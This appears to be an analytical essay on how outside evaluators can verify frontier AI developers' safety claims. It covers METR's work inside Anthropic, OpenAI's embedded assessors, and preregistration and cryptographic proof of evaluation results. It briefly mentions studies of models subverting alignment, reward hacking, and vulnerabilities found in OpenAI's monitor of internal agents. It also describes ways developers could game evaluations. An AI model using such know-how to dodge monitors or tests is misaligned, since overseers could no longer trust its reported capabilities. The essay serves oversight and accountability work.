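Even AAL-4 wouldn't show whether the elicitation was good enough, since a completely honest company can be bad at testing. The levels mainly describe how much an auditor has to trust the company. Brundage and colleagues treat rigour separately from the levels, and want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of just validating the company's.

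They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A conclusion about one snapshot of a system may be out of date within weeks if the company changes the model or its filters.

The contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all get more work if companies adopted the proposal. That is a reason to look carefully at its recommendations on access and pay, though it would be hard to write a useful paper on AI auditing without people who have tried it.

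### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In the most thorough outside examination of a developer so far, METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. The news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at about two and a half full-time people, so the project took roughly half a year of one person's time. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

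METR got better access than it had expected, according to Brinsa, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let METR put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

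METR had unusually good evidence about which models existed and when, and about what the staff thought was happening. Its evidence on elicitation and scoring was weaker because it worked from benchmark results that Anthropic supplied.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025.

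| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |
| Rates that wouldn't have surprised METR | Around 1.3 or 3 times |

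The wider range in the third row matters more than the confidence interval in the second. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, while the wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Someone who saw only "1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8" would have been too confident that Anthropic had sped up a lot.

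METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence other than benchmarks, and not everyone on the team shared it. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and gradable results. Summaries can easily drop these qualifications. For example, AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which sounds as if it covers all of the company's work.

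METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

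In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and combined it with other kinds to reach a more modest and more believable conclusion. An outsider with only the poll might have reported a dramatic speedup, and couldn't have said much about the cause from the benchmarks alone. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant despite its limits and notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

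### The evidence that readers can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

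Anthropic's stated reason was that this information could accelerate other AI developers. That is plausible for algorithmic progress, since a rival that learned which kinds of research were succeeding could move staff to them. METR reported this reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. If Anthropic had redacted a simple measurement, readers would only have to trust METR to report what it saw. Because the evidence was ambiguous, they also have to trust METR's interpretation, and other scientists can't offer a better one without seeing the evidence.

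In late November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of December 4. White declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information because the material was too commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

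The risk of helping competitors is a much better reason to withhold the material from the public than from a committee that could read it in confidence. Politicians may not be the right people to judge estimates of algorithmic progress, and confidential documents sometimes leak. But Anthropic could let a second group of evaluators see the same evidence and say whether they agree with METR, without publishing anything more. If both groups reached the same conclusion separately, it would be much more convincing than METR's conclusion alone.

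White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. That agreement makes it less likely that METR badly misunderstood the data, but Anthropic controlled which data METR saw.

METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. Readers know about this only because METR disclosed it. Anthropic may have had a harmless reason for dropping the check, such as the work of sorting the records.

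### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

A company can limit what an evaluator sees, cut passages from the evaluator's report, delay the report, or block its publication. The terms of access and publication have varied a lot, even between METR's own projects.

| Project | What the evaluator saw | The company's rights over the evaluator's report | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5 (2025) | The model and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | Review before publication | METR removed some details and longer extracts of the model's reasoning |
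| METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report (October 2026) | Only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report | Veto over publication, and redaction of any part | No redactions |
| METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic (November 2026) | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |
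| OpenAI's embedded assessments (from November 2026) | Material within a scope agreed with each evaluator | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay | Apollo Research and OpenAI disagree about the scope |

Lucas Sato of METR listed the redactions from the GPT-5 report in an online comment. They covered the extracts, details of the checklist and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that a company review was reasonable for a publication that METR didn't intend as formal oversight.

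Anthropic removed nothing from the review it could have vetoed but a great deal from the report where METR had more freedom, probably because the two projects involved very different material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. They made minor changes after feedback from the company and kept all their conclusions. An evaluator who sees less confidential information can reveal less of it, so the amount of redaction is a poor measure of how open a company is.

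A veto is still worse than a redaction right. If a company can block a review, readers see only the reviews it was willing to accept, and the evaluator's reputation can lend credibility to this selective reporting. A redacted report at least shows that the evaluator did the work. METR's latest terms also allow it to disclose whether Anthropic used its redaction right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material, which can help readers decide which findings to treat with more scepticism.

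METR has also judged the redactions in a company's own reports. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. METR (2026), a review of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the company's stated reasons. These reviews help readers because someone without the company's interests has looked at the missing text. Nobody has published a similar assessment of the redactions in METR's own report on acceleration.

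Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced more open terms on October 15. A team from METR now has "employee-like" access, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the reports but can't veto them. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between its own understanding of its systems and the evaluators' understanding. Six METR employees have workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

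A company can remove the most important evidence with a narrow redaction, for example by cutting only the three numbers that an evaluator's conclusion rests on.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would give outside evaluators employee-level access too. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and "cool off periods", which Brundage and colleagues, or critics of earlier arrangements, might ask about.

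OpenAI's pilot gives evaluators narrower access than Altman's promise suggested. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilot, but concluded that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning the September promise.

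A narrow scope can suit a specific question. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff will work at OpenAI and review how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. Six weeks may be enough to find serious faults in the evaluations, but it would be far too short to decide whether OpenAI's models are safe, which Transluce doesn't propose to do.

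Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan, in which six people would spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. They would look at whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning.

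Less than three weeks later, Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the project. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a social media post in which Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders can't tell who is right without the text of the agreement. If Meinke is right, Apollo will struggle to answer its question about internal use, however well it studies the training. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

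The dispute does show the value of one clause in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which allowed Apollo to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Without that right, an evaluator might have to choose between saying nothing and giving up its access, and readers might take "Apollo found no sign of subversion" as a much broader claim than it was.

### What companies do with the findings

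After an evaluator publishes a serious problem, the developer still has to fix it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of such fixes. The researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

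Most of these didn't call for a response. The researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented response from the company that was specific and proportionate.

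The study counted a response only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The 154 would include any warning that led a company to fix the problem without telling anyone, or to announce the fix without mentioning the evaluator. The result therefore doesn't show that companies ignore six out of seven serious warnings.

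OpenAI's update to the GPT-6.2 Astra variant that had weak refusals, for example, came too late for the study. It was a specific response to SecureBio's finding, but it would not have met the study's definition if only SecureBio had described it.

Companies have some reasons not to announce a fix. An announcement may help people attack older versions, and a lawyer may not want the company to admit the flaw existed. A developer may also solve a problem in its next model without linking the change to any one report. In other cases, the company may have examined the finding and disagreed with it.

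Still, undocumented fixes alone can't easily explain why the companies documented a response to only 25 of the 179 findings. If they had responded to all of them, they would have documented only one response in seven. If they documented half of their responses, they responded to about 50 findings, or 28%. The true figure could be anywhere from 14% to 100%, and the researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence of a consistent response.

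The study found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of these cases involved binding action.

A developer's documented response to a problem doesn't prove that the problem is fixed. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR hasn't verified this, so the fix is self-attested.

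The Belfer study compares evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the repairs. Even a rule requiring companies to answer every significant finding, if only to disagree, would make the 154 silent cases much easier to interpret.

### Access, money and immature methods

What outside evaluators can verify depends on the developer's cooperation. A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI can decline a request, interpret the scope of an evaluation narrowly, or decide not to invite an evaluator back. METR acknowledged in its report on acceleration that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. This risk may lead even an honest evaluator to choose the milder of two accurate sentences.

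METR has nonetheless published findings critical of the companies that host it, such as its doubts about Anthropic's August threshold decision. That is good evidence of METR's independence, but a company could look for a more lenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for favourable auditors. A legal right to the records would help more, because the evaluator wouldn't need to stay on good terms with the company. The EU's AI Office already has this right, and auditors in Illinois will get it in 2028.

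Money creates a similar problem. A mapping of 519 evaluations in 75 model reports classed 68% as internal, so at most about a third came from outside evaluators, some of whom get funding from developers they assess. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, which is a much smaller conflict than a fee.

Financial auditors also take money from the companies they audit, so payment alone doesn't make an audit worthless. But financial audits have had scandals too, and financial auditors work to detailed standards under a regulator's supervision, which AI evaluators mostly don't. Brundage and colleagues want AI evaluators to disclose all financial relationships, and think the field should urgently explore ways of paying them that make them less dependent on the companies. Anthropic agrees that evaluators shouldn't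 hold equity in the company they evaluate.

Conflicts of interest over jobs may be harder to remove. One member of the METR team had discussed a role with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Frontier companies want to hire the people who can judge their models. Cooling-off periods, during which someone can't move between a developer and its evaluator, would help but also shrink an already small pool of experts. Studying one question at one company took half a person-year, and a full audit would cover many questions.

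More money and better access wouldn't answer the objection that evaluation methods are immature. If Cotra is right that the science is too young for verification, an auditor who "verifies" a company's claim that its model won't undermine human control may be certifying a guess. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made a related point about METR's access to Anthropic, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter (EconoTimes quotes this from TechCrunch).

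This objection applies fully to only two of the six facts, whether the elicitation was strong enough and whether the conclusion follows. The other four are whether staff tested the snapshot they named, used the settings they described, reported all their runs and graded the answers correctly. These concern what people at the company did, so an auditor can check them with ordinary record-keeping and some spot checks, even if the science of AI risk is immature. The objection is weaker for weapons tests than for loss of control, because people at least know roughly what a dangerous weapons ability would look like.

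Checking only the easy facts carries some risk. The invented developer could pass an audit of all four with its 100 questions about harmless viruses, and would then describe the result in its press release as independently verified. The auditor's report should therefore list the facts the auditor didn't check as prominently as those it did. For the virology test, the auditor might state that the score of 59 is accurate, that the same runs also support a score of 74, and that it did not test whether better prompts would have raised either score.

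## Checking that no result has been left out

Outsiders who have only the released model will find it hardest to check whether the developer reported all its results. Even if a laboratory could repeat the invented developer's virology test and confirm the average of 59, it would learn nothing about a second biology test that the developer never mentioned, on which the model scored 85. Successfully rerunning the reported tests any number of times cannot prove that the report is complete, although a single leaked result can prove an omission.

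To check completeness, someone has to compare the report with a list of tests written before anyone knew the results. Medicine has had such lists for decades, so researchers have been able to measure how much goes missing without them.

### The missing antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including the failures. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before the trial starts, so the company can't later hide the trial or change what it was supposed to measure.

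*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files with the medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
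| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive, including the unpublished ones. The drugs still beat placebo on average, but the published results made the benefit look about a third larger than it was.

The researchers couldn't tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or editors had rejected them, but the effect on the doctor is the same. Repeating one of the 37 honestly reported positive trials might well have given another positive result, and the doctor still wouldn't have known about the 22 unpublished trials.

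The 11 negative trials that appeared as positive are a subtler problem, because they were not missing. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which covers 105 antidepressant trials including these 74, describes how this happens. Articles left out unfavourable outcomes, or replaced the trial's main measure with a secondary one that had a better result. Only the FDA's files revealed this. An AI developer could do the same. It might plan to report the average number of questions the model gets right across five runs, find that this is 59, and instead publish the 74 that the model got right in at least one run.

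### How well trial registration works

The FDA uses its files mainly to approve drugs. The public register is ClinicalTrials.gov, a website that opened in 2000. Researchers enter a trial's design and main outcome at the start and add the results later. Few registered their trials at first. In 2004, a committee of medical journal editors announced that they would publish only trials that had been registered in advance, and registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005.

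A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials of drugs and medical devices. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, a trial must currently be registered within 21 days of the first patient enrolling, and its summary results must be reported within 12 months of its primary completion date.

The law seems to have helped. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind approvals of neuropsychiatric drugs. Before the law applied, 64% of the trials were on the register and 10% had posted results there. Afterwards, all of them were registered and had posted results. The number of unsuccessful trials that stayed unpublished fell from 10 of 29 to 0 of 6, though six trials is a small sample.

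Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in a follow-up to the 2008 study, found a smaller improvement. They looked at 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, 15 of them negative. Journals accurately reported seven of those 15 (47%), compared with 11% of the negative trials of older drugs, measured the same way. Six others were never published. The last two appeared only in an article that pooled them and used a different method of handling patients who dropped out, which made the combined result look positive. Turner and colleagues credit the new rules with much of the progress but think that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced it anyway.

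People take a trial register less seriously when no approval depends on it. In October 2020, thirty British universities had 1,468 trials with overdue results on ClinicalTrials.gov, and *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted only four that US law covered. Even when the law applies, it may go unenforced. By 2022, the US government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected. Registered results also don't always match the published ones. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) found at least one discrepancy in 74% of the late-stage trials they checked in high-impact journals.

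So a register needs someone to compare it with the publications, preferably someone who can withhold something the researcher wants. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, and a journal can reject an article. An American AI developer needs neither that kind of approval nor a journal article to launch a model.

### A register for AI evaluations

A register for AI evaluations could work in five steps:

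1. **Write the plan.** For each test, staff record the questions, the model version, the prompts and tools, the number of attempts, the scoring method, when they will stop, and what score would cross the threshold. They also decide how they will count refusals, crashed runs and tests they end up skipping.
2. **Deposit the plan before testing.** It can go into a public registry that stamps it with the date, or to a third party that keeps it confidential. The developer can also publish just a cryptographic hash of it.
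3. **Log every run.** The testing software records the date, model version, settings and result automatically, including for runs that fail or that staff abandon.
4. **Account for every entry.** The model report gives a result for each planned test, or explains why there isn't one.
5. **Compare.** An outside evaluator checks the report against the plan and the log.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. The standard function SHA-256 turns a document of any length into 64 characters, and changing a single comma produces a completely different hash. Nobody can work out the document from its hash alone, but someone who guessed the wording of a short plan could hash the guess and check for a match. The developer should therefore add a long random string to the plan before hashing it. When the developer later publishes the plan and the string, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that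 the plan hasn't changed.

Hashing each test separately is better than hashing the whole plan. Readers then know from the start that there are, say, 12 tests, and the developer can reveal 11 of them and keep a sensitive one sealed.

A dishonest developer could deposit two plans for the virology test, one with a threshold of 55 and another with 65. After the model scores 59, the developer reveals only the plan with 65. To prevent this, the registry has to list every deposit under the developer's name, including those the developer never reveals.

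Hashes can protect the log too. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, deleting one run changes every later hash. The developer could still quietly rebuild the whole log, so it would have to deposit the latest hash regularly, perhaps every day, to prevent this.

### Twelve planned tests and eight published results

Suppose the invented developer registers 12 biology tests and a rule that the model reaches the threshold if it beats the human experts on at least three. A skipped test counts as a win for the model, so staff can't avoid the threshold by skipping tests. The developer then publishes eight results, all below the experts', and announces that the model doesn't reach the threshold.

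| What the reader has | What the reader knows | Is the announcement right? |
|---|---|---|
| The eight results | The model lost to the experts on eight tests, out of an unknown number | No way to tell |
| The results and the register | Four tests are missing, and the model may have won anywhere from none to all of them | Only if no more than two of the four count against the model |
| The results, the register and an account of each missing test | How each of the 12 counts | The reader can work it out |

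The developer now has to explain the four gaps. Staff skipped an uplift study and a laboratory exercise because of the launch date, and under the rule both count against the model. On another test, the model lost to the experts. The details were hazardous, so the developer showed them to a government institute, which confirmed the result. The model won on the remaining test, so that test and the two skipped ones count against it, which is enough to reach the threshold.

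All eight published scores were accurate, and an outside laboratory could have reproduced them. Without the register, the announcement would have looked well supported.

Refusing to explain the gaps wouldn't help the developer much. Once a test is on the register, readers know that the developer either has a result or skipped the test, and they can reasonably assume the worst.

The register shows only whether the developer has reported a result for every test in its plan. If the developer had registered just the eight tests it expected the model to fail, and reported all eight, the register would show nothing missing. An expert therefore has to judge the plan as well, ideally before the tests begin.

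### Proposals and early examples

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal, a protocol that divides an evaluation into six phases. Some of the team work at the European Commission's AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. Evaluators deposit their plan, which can be public or private, at the end of the third phase, before they collect data. At the end of the sixth, they complete the registration with a report that explains every departure from the plan. The protocol isn't designed for uplift studies, which Carro and colleagues suggest could follow the practices of psychology and the social sciences.

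*Evaluation Cards* includes a long checklist with questions about selective reporting. One is "Was the evaluation run on any previous model versions and not reported?" Another is about how evaluators deal with the risk that unwelcome results go unpublished. *Evaluation Cards* also suggests publishing hashes of plans that must stay private, and calls for two registrations, one before the evaluators build the test and another before they run it.

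The *Evaluation Cards* database has a field for a link to a preregistration that was empty for all 635 benchmarks. This is weak evidence about what evaluators do, because the field is optional and a developer's private tests wouldn't be in the database. But *PRML Tamper Evident Pre Commitment for AI Evaluation Claims*, a funding pitch for a file format that would make such commitments checkable, also reports that adoption is close to zero.

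The STREAM standard (McCaslin et al.) gives some credit for preregistration. To get full marks on one criterion, a developer must state whether it registered its interpretation of the results beforehand, either publicly or with a "credible third party". None of the three company reports from spring 2025 earned even half marks on this criterion.

Carro and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has said it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality. This suggests that planning ahead is practical for people who test frontier models to tight deadlines. But a plan helps readers of the results only if they or someone they trust can see it.

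Academic researchers have tried several ways to show that they left no result out. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports the outcome of all ten hypotheses that its team registered internally, but acknowledges that outsiders can't audit the timestamps, so the claim that they were registered in advance is self-attested. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a small study of a content-generation system, fixed its scoring and stopping rules beforehand, limited how often the team could modify the system, and kept every failed attempt.

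California's SB 53 could give a developer's register some legal force. If a large developer's safety framework promised to account for every registered test, the developer would break the law by leaving one unexplained.

### Objections and ways round the register

A plan can specify which models to test by giving a rule, such as "the last snapshot before release, and a helpful-only copy made from it". Models change quickly, so a plan that names a particular snapshot may be out of date within a week.

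*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows this can work. The researchers first ran 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered their method and a rule for choosing future models, which covered mid-tier conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They then tested the first eligible model released, Grok 4.20, as the main check, and five later ones as a follow-up.

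If the plan has to change, the developer can file a dated amendment that gives the reason and lists the results staff had already seen. Late changes can be honest, as OpenAI's correction of GPT-6 Astra's medical scores was. The amendment at least lets readers see that the change came after the score.

Registration also takes time. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues for making it compulsory in AI research but concedes that it can lengthen projects and add stress. Carro and colleagues consider their protocol unsuitable for evaluations on very short timelines and for routine ones with settled methods. But routine tests seem the easiest to cover with a simpler register. A developer could deposit one standing plan and apply it to every new model, and readers would notice if the developer dropped a test.

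Exploratory testing is harder to plan in advance, because good red-teamers follow up whatever surprises them. The developer can still register the aim and the number of hours, log the sessions, and label the findings as exploratory. It can also plan some of the follow-up work. At the AI Security Institute, a worrying result in the quick automated tests triggers slower manual ones, and a developer could put a similar rule in its plan.

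A strict plan could even make dangerous-capability evaluations worse. If testers could use only the prompts they had registered, they would have to ignore a better one they thought of halfway through. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* makes a similar point about statistical prediction, where choosing the type of model in advance can be needlessly restrictive. Picking the best of many scores exaggerates a model's ability, which is a problem in a programming test but the safer mistake in a weapons test. The plan should therefore set a minimum amount of effort and let testers do more, provided they log it.

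The most serious objection is that a developer can run the tests before registering them. Staff could try 40 biology tests in private, pick the 12 with the lowest scores and register a plan for only those. Carro and colleagues hope that public registration will discourage this, because reviewers may ask for changes that a finished study can't incorporate. That could work for an uplift study that took months, but it won't do much for a question set that staff can modify and rerun overnight.

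Registering before the model exists gives stronger protection, since nobody can have tested it yet. Even then, staff could choose tests on which the previous model did badly. The best remedy is probably a log audit, in which an outside evaluator searches internal records for runs made before the deposit date. The evaluator would find the 40 tests if staff ran them through the normal software.

Finally, a public register could reveal sensitive information. An attacker who read an entry about making a particular virus more transmissible would learn what a well-informed company considers possible, and an entry about an unannounced ability would help competitors. Publishing only a hash of each sensitive entry, or depositing the entry confidentially, solves most of this problem. The developer would still have to show those entries to a government institute or another trusted evaluator, because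 until someone checks a document against its hash, the hash proves only that some document existed.

No log can rule out that someone ran a test elsewhere. A test of 100 questions takes so little computing power that an auditor comparing the log with the company's total usage would probably miss it. Catching a secret test may therefore depend on an employee reporting it. A log entry also doesn't prove that the model it names gave the answers, even if nobody has altered the entry since.

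## Proving which model produced a score

A developer could prove which model produced a score by publishing the test questions and the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced), so that anyone could repeat the test. But developers usually have good reasons to keep both secret, so they need a way to prove it without revealing either.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that users can't check whether a reply came from the model the developer names or from a cheaper one that a routing service substituted. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, adds that outside evaluators can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves.

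*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for developers to publish a cryptographic proof with each benchmark result, so that readers would not have to take the result on trust. In this version, the model's weights stay private but the test questions are public. The main alternative is to run the test on special hardware that signs a record of what it ran.

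### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the model with a certain fingerprint gave a certain answer to a certain question. The developer and the reader go through four steps:

1. The developer commits to the model by publishing a short fingerprint of its weights, much as it could publish a hash of a test plan. Different weights would have a different fingerprint.
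2. The model answers the question, and the developer's software records the intermediate results of the calculation.
3. The software turns this record into a proof that every step follows from the committed weights and the question.
4. The reader runs a checking program on the fingerprint, the question, the answer and the proof. This doesn't require the weights.

The third step lets the reader check the calculation without repeating it, by encoding the record as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the developer changes even one number in the record, the resulting polynomial differs from the correct one at almost every point. Checking a single random point will almost certainly expose the change. With a degree of one million and 2⁶⁴ possible points, a false record would have at most about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of passing. Real systems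 combine many such checks and mix in random numbers so that the values the reader sees reveal nothing about the weights.

The reader has to trust the mathematics and the checking program, but not the developer or any hardware. If the questions are secret, the developer can commit to them as well and prove the grading along with the answers. Proving the grading is fairly simple for multiple-choice questions, but when a second language model grades the answers, the developer also has to prove that model's calculations.

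### FlashProve and Sable

For years, these proofs required far too much computation to be practical for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that they were still thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters and public weights. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve averages about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens on one Nvidia H100 chip.

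The same month, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described a rival system from the company MoonMath.ai.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 17 billion | 32 billion parameters |
| Computing compared with a normal run | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
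| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No (about 20,000 proofs would reveal them) |
| Covers random sampling of words | No | Yes |

The two overhead figures aren't directly comparable, because each team measured against its own normal run. An overhead of 72 times is far too much for every customer reply, but an evaluation is a much smaller job. If each question and answer in the virology test fits in 1,000 tokens, five runs come to 500,000 tokens. At FlashProve's published speed, one H100 could prove them in about 76 minutes, and a reader could check all 500 proofs in under two and a half hours.

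The developer could prove even less by committing to all 500 answers and then proving only 30 that an outsider picks at random. If it had faked 50 of the answers, the chance of catching at least one would be about 96%, because the chance that all 30 are genuine is about 0.9³⁰, or 4%.

Answers from models that reason at length are harder to prove, because these models can write thousands of tokens before answering, which is more than FlashProve can handle. Sable takes 398 seconds to prove a text of 16,384 tokens, so 500 answers of that length would take one chip 55 hours. The proofs would also leak some information about the weights. For agent tasks, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proof systems cover only the model's own calculation, so a provider could still invent the output of a tool the model used. In a hacking test, for example, the developer could make an attack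 fail by feeding the model false results from the target computer.

Solberg lists other limits of FlashProve. By default, a proof covers only the model's most likely next token. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser standard. A reply that has been cut short also passes as a shorter reply. This matters for danger scores because a developer could stop the model just before the useful part of an answer and still have a valid proof. Solberg has a competing system to promote, but also credits FlashProve with smaller proofs and better protection of the weights.

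Both systems also prove the calculations of a modified model. Chips normally run models on rounded decimal numbers, whose last digits can change with the number of requests processed at once. A tiny difference can change one word, and then everything after it. FlashProve and Sable avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers. On samples of Wikipedia text, FlashProve's version picks a different next token than the original at 7 to 9% of positions, and Sable's does at 14%. Test scores seem to move much less. Solberg found that the whole-number versions of two models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Still, a developer that proves a score for the whole-number version but sells the original hasn't quite proved its product's score.

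*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to remove this gap by proving that each step of an ordinary run stays within an allowed rounding error. In calibration runs on five models, the method rejected none of about 3.8 million pieces of honest calculation. This result is encouraging, but these runs don't test whether the method detects cheating.

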